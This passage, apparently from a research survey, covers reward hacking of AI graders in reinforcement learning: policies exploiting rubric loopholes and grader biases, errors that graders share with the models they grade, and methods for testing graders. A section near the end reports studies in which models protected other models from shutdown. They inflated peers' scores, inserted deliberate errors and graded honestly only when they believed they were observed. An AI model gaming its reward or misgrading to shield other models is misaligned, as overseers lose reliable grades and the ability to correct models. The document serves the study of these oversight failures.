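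Exposure helped less in predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. The grader's general accuracy scored 0.379, so the more accurate graders were, if anything, exploited more. One grader with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was made from was exploited in one of three.

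Exploitation occurred only on problems that the original policy rarely solved. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards explains much of this. On hard problems, the exploitable graders accepted about a fifth of responses early in training, so an accepted exploit scored well above its group's average and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds, so the same exploit received an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

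Blocking a loophole delayed exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, and each time the policy exploited a different pattern 10 or 20 steps later. In two other runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which left the winner unchanged. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in three of these four runs, but it predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern dominates a policy's output, another that the grader accepts more often can displace it, as happened in several runs.

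The evidence comes from one small policy, 300 training steps and patterns that the researchers planted. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. A larger policy might invent an exploit that nobody has listed, and its frequency then couldn't be measured. Planting may matter less for rubrics, though. Any policy often writes answers that meet half of a compound criterion, so the exposure of Mahmoud's three kinds of error is probably high from the start.

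### Biases that accompany good work

Graders also reward features that appear in both good and bad answers, such as a confident tone or a particular layout. Real graders have many such biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias of their own. One grader scored the response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained a chosen feature. The first score shows whether quality is changing, and the second shows whether the policy has learned to include the feature.

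Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and paired each with four features that earned a bonus: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of its own answer and a set format. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. They suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to come across it, which fits Lyu's account.

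The time it took varied from 68 steps to 478. To explain the difference, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, so the odds ratio is 0.53. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

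| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature that the bias rewarded was more closely correlated with success. This is probably because training on the genuine part of the reward also makes such features more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often before it has learned anything about the bonus. Six runs are limited evidence for a general rule, but the order was the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. If the rule holds, the biases that policies find first are also the hardest to notice, because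 early on they look like improvement at the task.

Once a policy had found a bias, use of the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The set format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

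### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A rubric that never changes gives the policy a fixed target. Many criteria are also generic, so one trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, can earn credit on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at every training step. Within a step, it uses the same reduced rubric for all responses to a prompt so that their scores are comparable. The grader still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

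Removing criteria at random keeps the average signal pointing the same way but makes some parts of it noisier. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of removal. One response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both leads now average 2 points, but the first is always 0 or 4, while the second is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. Noise slows learning, so the policy should learn narrow exploits, which gain on few criteria, more slowly than broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

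They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, supplied a gold score on different test prompts. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell more than 20 points from its peak. The table shows average gold scores late in training (steps 400 to 600), with the better of two dropout rates, 30% and 50%.

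| Policy size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Choosing the better rate after the fact slightly overstates the benefit, and each setting had only one run. One of the twelve dropout runs showed no gain, but the improvement is otherwise consistent, and the score on the full rubric for the training task hardly changed. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The best gold score during training was about the same with and without dropout, and at the 50% rate the largest science policy still lost 16 points from its peak. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also did worse than leaving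 the rubric unchanged.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect, because a requirement that appears in three criteria, each with a 50% chance of removal, disappears completely only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, so that the whole requirement disappears half the time. This improved the gold score further in both fields and at every size.

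### Repairing the rubric itself

Dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for missing criteria before training begins. They give the example of a rubric that asks only for the capital of France, under which an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such cases automatically:

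1. One model writes an answer that should satisfy the current rubric despite a serious defect.
2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the defective answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks the revision, and the search begins again, for up to seven rounds.

Each criterion in the revised rubric must contain a single requirement, which should also reduce the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found with compound criteria.

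The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model had written in one attempt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out defective answers, accuracy rose to just 71.7%.

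Policies trained with the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. In one case, a competing method was slightly ahead on plain win rate (40.0% to 39.6%) but behind after adjusting for length (31.9% to 33.6%). Yang, Zhang and colleagues reasonably call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not report how the training reward and an independent score diverged during training, and accuracy on existing pairs has been a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands optimisation. The repairs also cover only defects that the separate judge can recognise.

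The third option is to revise the rubric during training, when the policy's exploits are visible. Shan and Shao describe systems that update their criteria from the policy's outputs and failures, but warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift from their original purpose. A rising score is then harder to interpret, because the standard has changed along with the answers. Scores would be comparable again if a grader that took no part in the updates scored saved responses from several stages of training against one fixed rubric.

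## Biases and blind spots that graders share with the models they grade

A second grader can expose the first one's errors only where the two differ. Language-model graders and the policies they grade are trained on similar text with similar methods, and sometimes come from the same parent model. Some of the graders' errors come from surface features such as length, and a developer can measure and partly correct these. Others are mistakes about the subject that the grader and the policy both make, which are harder to find because nothing in the training loop contradicts them.

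### Order, length and tone

To measure a bias, researchers change a feature that should not matter and count how many verdicts change with it. Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench this way, using pairs of responses that people had ranked. For most biases, a language model rewrote both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better response was still better. To test for order bias, the researchers swapped the two responses. Their *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Counting only initially correct verdicts helps separate bias from lack of knowledge.

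The table gives the rates, in per cent, for four language models from 2025, one reward model and, for history, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Grader | Order | Length | Confident tone | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 15.5 | 6.3 | 20.4 |
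| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 35.3 | 41.1 |

The Skywork model has no figure for order because it scores each response alone. The 2025 models are far less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their rates probably overstate the bias that remains. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, the changes turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about two percentage points, and some of its measured sensitivity must be general instability rather than bias. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

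Accuracy on unaltered pairs is a poor predictor of these biases. Two reward models in the benchmark were each about 83% accurate, but one had an overall sensitivity of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

The order in which responses appear can largely determine the verdicts of weaker graders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had graders from four families of open models compare responses in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high, because if a grader picks response A with the same probability p each time, two independent verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, turns each of these pairs into a tie and loses whatever the grader could tell about which response was better.

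Biases also show up in a grader's internal state. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added misleading cues to answers, such as a label attributing the text to GPT-4 or to GPT-2, and recorded how the grader's internal state changed. Each type of cue shifted the state in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to the state reproduced the biased scores on answers without cues, and subtracting it restored the original scores on answers with them. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. These experiments used three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, so they are only suggestive for larger graders.

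### Preference for familiar text

Several studies from 2024 found that some language models rate their own output more highly than that of other models. One proposed cause is that a model recognises its own style, or finds it familiar, and gives it undeserved credit. Another is that the model's answers are better, and a fair grader would also prefer them. Comparing a grader's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of other models' answers isn't enough on its own to tell which explanation is right.

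Awuni and colleagues show that that comparison can exaggerate a grader's bias or hide it. In their experiment, each grader judged responses from all four model families, including its own, but never text it had written itself. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's responses 62.0% of the available points and the other families' responses 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The other three graders also rated Qwen's responses well, at 54.4%, so Qwen gained only 7.6 points from a related grader. The Yi grader gave Yi's responses 49.7%, about the same as it gave the rest, but the other graders gave them only 42.1%, so Yi also gained 7.6 points. Measured the same way, the gain was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

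Better answers explain about half of Qwen's apparent bias, but a real family preference remains. As an outside check, the researchers added human judgements of quality to their statistical model, and the estimated family effect hardly changed. The two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so small differences in quality could still have gone undetected.

Familiarity seems to be a large part of the cause. The researchers calculated the probability each grader assigned to each token in the responses. The typical probability was about 50% for text from the grader's own family and 25% for text from other families. When they accounted for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. This is a correlation, and predictable text may have other qualities that graders reward. The models were also fairly weak graders from 2024, matching the human consensus on only 57.1%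 of pairs.

Results for newer models are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every grader it tested on tasks combining images and text. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o, so it does not simply disappear as models improve.

*Preference leakage* is a related problem that occurs when a model helps to create a policy's training data and later grades that policy. For example, a developer might have a model write 50,000 demonstrations, train a policy to imitate them, and then use the same model as the grader. The policy now writes text that is familiar to its grader, so the policy may score well for resembling the grader. Awuni and colleagues, who credit Li and colleagues (2026) with describing preference leakage, did not test for it, but their result on familiarity would lead us to expect it. The same concern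 applies to Sharma's experiments, where GPT-4 was both teacher and judge.

Choosing a grader from another company is sensible, but models from different companies can still be similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

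### Mistakes that the grader also makes

A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose a policy gets 600 of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions right, and a grader that would get 800 right marks the policy's answers by comparing them with its own. The grader agrees with 550 of the policy's 600 correct answers. It rejects 250 of the 400 wrong ones because it answers those questions correctly. On the remaining 150 questions, both models are wrong. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would agree on a third of these, or 50, and the grader would accept 600 answers in total, which happens to match the number the policy got right. If they instead agree on 60% of the 150, the grader accepts 90 wrong answers and the policy's measured accuracy rises to 64%. The false-positive rate rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, although the grader is no less accurate.

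The 60% figure is the average Kim and colleagues found across pairs of 71 models on questions with four options. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

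Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether graders favour models that make similar mistakes. They needed a measure that doesn't call two models similar just because both are accurate, so they defined

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

in which chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracies would reach. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is 0.31. The full measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

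Nine graders then judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. This can happen without any preference for familiar writing, because a grader that shares a model's misconceptions will mark that model's wrong answers as correct.

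Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and found that strong models gained more when their weak supervisors' mistakes differed from theirs. On average, training on the weak labels raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points and training on correct labels by 11.2. The researchers estimate that a strong model could gain 14.1 points if it also learned to answer correctly everything its supervisor got right. The ceiling normally used to calculate the performance gap recovered may therefore be too low.

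More worryingly, Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Faulty answer keys might explain part of the trend, since two capable models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly will appear to share an error. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, but this doesn't rule out mislabelling. Their evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that they did not show that similarity causes the higher scores.

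### Why shared errors matter more than frequent ones

In a hypothetical example, two graders score a policy whose answers are wrong 20% of the time. Grader A accepts 15% of wrong answers, roughly at random. Grader B rejects every wrong answer except one misconception that it shares with the policy, which it always accepts. That misconception appears in 1% of the policy's answers, so B's false-positive rate is only 5% and B looks three times as good as A. But in training, A gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.15 and right answers close to 1, so training still favours right answers. B gives the misconception full reward every time, so training against B doesn't discourage it. If the misconception is also easier to produce than the right answer, it can become more common.

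As with ensembles of reward models, combining graders reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If three graders each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Now suppose that half of each grader's errors are common to all three. All three then fail together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%, and the majority is wrong in 0.8% of those cases. The majority's total error rate is about 5.8%, twice the earlier figure. With nine graders, the majority is wrong 0.09% of the time if errors are independent and 5.0% of the time if half are shared. Adding more graders with the same shared errors cannot push the rate below 5%.

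Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli converted the correlation between the graders' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

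effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. Even when the graders were unanimous, they were wrong on 9% of items. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent graders with the same individual weaknesses would be expected to reach about 94%. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of this shortfall.

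Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently. But models also tend to choose the same wrong answers in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

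A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 graders for labelling products in online shops and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. The errors of graders from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for graders from different families, so adding a grader from a new family helps more than adding one from a family already on the panel. A developer without an answer key also may not know which single grader is best.

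### When a different family is enough

If shared errors are the main problem, an equally capable model with different weaknesses might be as useful for checking as a stronger one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with open models of up to 8 billion parameters. One model answered a question, and a second read the answer without writing anything. The researchers then calculated the second model's *perplexity*, which rises as the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens falls. For a one-token answer, a probability of 80% gives a perplexity of 1.25 and a probability of 1% gives 100. High perplexity signals a possible mistake, even if the first model was confident.

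They scored the signal by how often a wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. A larger gap in accuracy between the two models made no measurable difference, and the best results came from pairs of similar size from different families. On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers to factual questions, a more capable checker did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. A checker of the same size often lacked the same facts as the model it was checking, so its perplexity did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

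The MMLU result is encouraging, but the models of the same size were not equally accurate. In the most successful pair, the checker was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the model it checked, and no checker was less accurate than the model it checked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about supervising a more capable policy. Reading an answer was also a weak way to check mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, perplexity scored 0.62. Having the second model solve each problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90, but took more computation.

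A second grader's independence can also depend on what it reads. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B questions containing misleading cues, such as a claim that most respondents had chosen a particular option. An auditor from another model family then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of these questions correctly when working alone, the best result of any model, but only 40.0% as an auditor, apparently because the biased reasoning misled it. GPT-4o answered 88.7% correctly as an auditor on the same questions. When the cue was the user's opinion, however, it managed 64.0%, slightly worse than Qwen without an auditor. How well a model resists a bias on its own therefore doesn't predict how well it corrects that bias in other models.

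### Graders that misreport on purpose

The errors described so far can occur even in a grader that reports its best estimate. A capable grader might also recognise that a response is bad and deliberately score it as good. Average accuracy would be a poor safeguard, because the grader could misreport rarely and selectively. If it gave false scores in the 1% of cases with the most at stake, its measured accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Copies of one model would also tend to behave alike in the same situation, so a panel of copies could all misreport the same cases without communicating.

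A grader can misgrade deliberately only if it has a goal that a false score would serve and enough information to work out how the score will be used. The misgrading is more likely to go unnoticed if the grader can also detect when people are checking. An agent with access to files that show whose work it is grading, and that a low score will lead to a shutdown, has much more of this information than a reward model that receives only a prompt and a response. Developers can make misgrading harder by hiding the author and the consequences from the grader, and by comparing a random sample of its scores with independent judgements. These comparisons work best on tasks with clear answers, because on fuzzy tasks a false score can look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

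Direct evidence is recent and limited. According to *Context Over Content* (2026), earlier work had not tested whether a grader's verdicts change when it is told how they will affect the model it is grading. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), studied situations in which a model could act to protect another model from being shut down. All the tested models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected themselves or other models through misaligned behaviour, such as introducing deliberate errors or interfering with the shutdown process. The Jerusalem Post reported that the misaligned behaviour included inflating other models' scores on grading tasks. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that, in some cases, a grader appeared to mark accurately when it believed people were watching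 and altered the scores when it believed they were not.

These experiments indicate that current models can misgrade to protect another model without being instructed to. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where a grader marks thousands of short responses and usually has no information about what will happen to any model. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour, and a model's reasons are hard to infer from its actions. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested successive training stages of one small model, OLMo-3-7B. The effect stayed almost equally strong from imitation through preference training to the final version, although the kind of misbehaviour changed. This is slight evidence that standard preference training doesn't remove the tendency.

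An inflated score does not prove intent. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor assessed 23 packages of research material in which the researchers had planted faults. In 17 of them, it rounded its average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. It identified one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases but did not lower the corresponding score as far as the rubric required. The paper treats both as known weaknesses of AI graders and suggests that the grader should only list faults and a fixed formula should calculate the verdict. This would prevent the rounding, but a grader could still deliberately leave a fault off the list.

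## Testing a grader before and during training

To be useful, tests of a grader have to measure particular kinds of error and continue after training begins. Developers choosing a grader usually look first at its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match trusted verdicts. Accuracy is an average over the answers in a test, but a policy in training produces a different mix of answers, and that mix changes as the policy learns.

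### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 95% on any mix of the two. If the policy solves 5% of its training problems, 50 of every 1,000 answers are right and 950 are wrong. The grader accepts about 48 of each, so half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

A grader that rejected every answer would also be 95% accurate on these problems, although a policy could learn nothing from it. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for a measure that exposes such graders, the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones. The useful grader scores 95% and the one that rejects everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. The measure is a rescaled version of Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

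J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The difference a grader measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by J. If one model solves 10 percentage points more problems than another, a grader with a J of 0.9 accepts its answers 9 percentage points more often. With a J of 0.3, the gap is only 3 points, which noise can easily hide.

This makes J a good measure for ranking models but less suitable for choosing a training signal. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones also has a J of 0.9. On the problems above, it would reward no mistakes, while the first grader rewards as many mistakes as solutions. For training on hard problems, the false-positive rate needs to be tested separately.

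### How many wrong answers to check

To estimate that rate, a developer collects answers known to be wrong and counts how many the grader accepts. A grader with a false-positive rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of rejecting 300 wrong answers in a row. If the grader accepts none of 300, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The number of wrong answers needed is about 3 divided by the limit being tested, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the grader accepts one wrong answer, the developer needs about 470 answers instead of 300 to support the 1% limit with the same confidence.

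Even a 1% rate may be too high, since it would still leave 17% of accepted answers wrong on the hard problems above. Lowering that share to 10% requires a rate of about 0.56%, and to confirm that rate, the grader must be tested on about 540 wrong answers and accept none of them.

The guarantee covers only answers like those in the sample. Three hundred answers to ten prompts are weaker evidence than one answer to each of 300 prompts, because a grader that misreads a prompt may misjudge every answer to it. Rare exploits are a bigger problem, because one that appears in 1 of 10,000 wrong answers has only a 3% chance of being among the 300 but can still come up often in a training run, which draws far more responses. Developers can look for such exploits with a second sample of answers written to fool the grader. They should report those results separately, since how well a grader resists deliberate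 attacks is weak evidence of how often it accepts ordinary mistakes.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Public benchmarks save developers from collecting all these answers themselves. *RewardBench* (2024), the first in wide use, contained prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. As reward models improved, it became a poor predictor of how well they would work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

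*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response above three worse ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Cases | What the reward model must recognise | How the researchers decided which responses were good |
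|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule, and people checked the quality |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | The appropriate choice between complying and refusing | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check |
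| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | The bad responses answered slightly altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers | People wrote the cases with help from AI |

A case in the ties domain might ask for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all seven right answers above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences in score among the right ones. Otherwise training might do more to make the policy always say "red" than to stop it saying "brown".

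Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The factuality labels are the weakest part of the design, because if the two labelling models and the reward model shared a misconception, the reward model's wrong verdict would be counted as correct. Malik and colleagues spot-checked these labels but did not verify every one.

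### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it selects responses. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, so they accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in quality.

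They then trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and an existing model trained directly on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the existing model, so a higher score within that range gave no visible benefit.

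It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model. When they didn't, performance after training dropped significantly, even with some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model and apply it to their own starting model. But there is evidence that related models share errors, so a sensible compromise is to train against a reward model from the policy's own family and check the results with graders from other families.

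Neither experiment tested how well a reward model withstands heavy optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats, by the formula for best-of-n sampling. In the PPO runs, Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the policy from any point in training, which hides any later decline. Benchmark accuracy is also not the only property that matters. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that results also depend on how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but scores them almost equally gives the policy little to learn from.

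*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test graders that receive written evaluation skills. It drops the ties and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop the skills and the rest to test them. But choosing the best of four responses doesn't show how often a grader would accept a bad response on its own, because a grader could choose correctly in every case and still give all four responses full marks when scoring them separately.

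### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert ones

Developers also use graders to estimate how often a model succeeds. A large sample removes the random error in an AI grader's average but not its bias. If experts grade a small random part of the same sample, their verdicts can reveal the bias. *Prediction-powered inference* adds the average difference between expert and AI grades to the overall AI average:

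estimate = AI average on the large sample + (expert average − AI average on the small sample)

Suppose an AI grader accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, experts accept 70% and the AI accepts 78%. The AI's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the share experts would accept overall is 72%. The precision of this estimate depends on how consistently the AI and expert grades differ, not just on the size of the correction. If the AI accepted 24 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 8 that they accepted, the standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the expert labels alone.

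Refined versions give the AI grades less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and a very large number of AI grades, the fraction of expert labels saved equals the square of the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, the correlation is 0.6, so the saving is 36%, and 200 expert labels combined with AI grades give an estimate as precise as about 310 expert labels alone.

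*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no correction of this kind can save more than about half of the expert labels when the grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, as may happen when a developer tests its newest model. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the grader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The grader is most informative if it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. It then rejects 20% of answers, half of which are right, and the squared correlation is 0.44. If it instead misses half of the wrong answers and rejects an equal number of right ones, the squared correlation is 0.20. As the model and the grader improve together, the best case approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it.

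Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice than this limit allows. The result applies to estimating an average score, so it doesn't rule out using a weaker grader for training. But it does mean that developers cannot replace most expert labels with a weaker grader's grades where experts are scarcest.

### Modelling the grader's errors

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about what kinds of errors the grader makes. The alternative is to estimate how many failures it catches and how many good responses it wrongly flags, and then work backwards from the share it flags overall. The Rogan-Gladen correction does this:

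failure rate = (share flagged − share of good responses flagged) / (share of failures flagged − share of good responses flagged)

If a grader flags 23% of responses, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good responses, the estimated failure rate is (0.23 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 19%. If it actually flags 15% of good responses, the estimate falls to 12%. Small errors in the measured error rates can change the estimate considerably, and such errors can easily arise when the rates are measured on a few dozen expert labels.

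*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range determined by the expert labels. For instance, if the grader caught 16 of 20 failures that the experts found, the method would allow its true catch rate to lie between roughly 67% and 87%. More expert labels narrow the range.

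The constraint makes the estimate less variable, but biases it somewhat if the true rate lies outside the range. Shen and colleagues report up to about 9% less mean squared error than simpler methods. A version that estimates error rates separately for cases where the grader is more and less confident had up to about 30% less error than the strongest competitor. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels. Both families of methods assume that the expert-labelled answers are representative of the rest, so labels from the start of training can't correct grades given later, after the policy has learned to exploit the grader.

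### Comparing an AI grader with people

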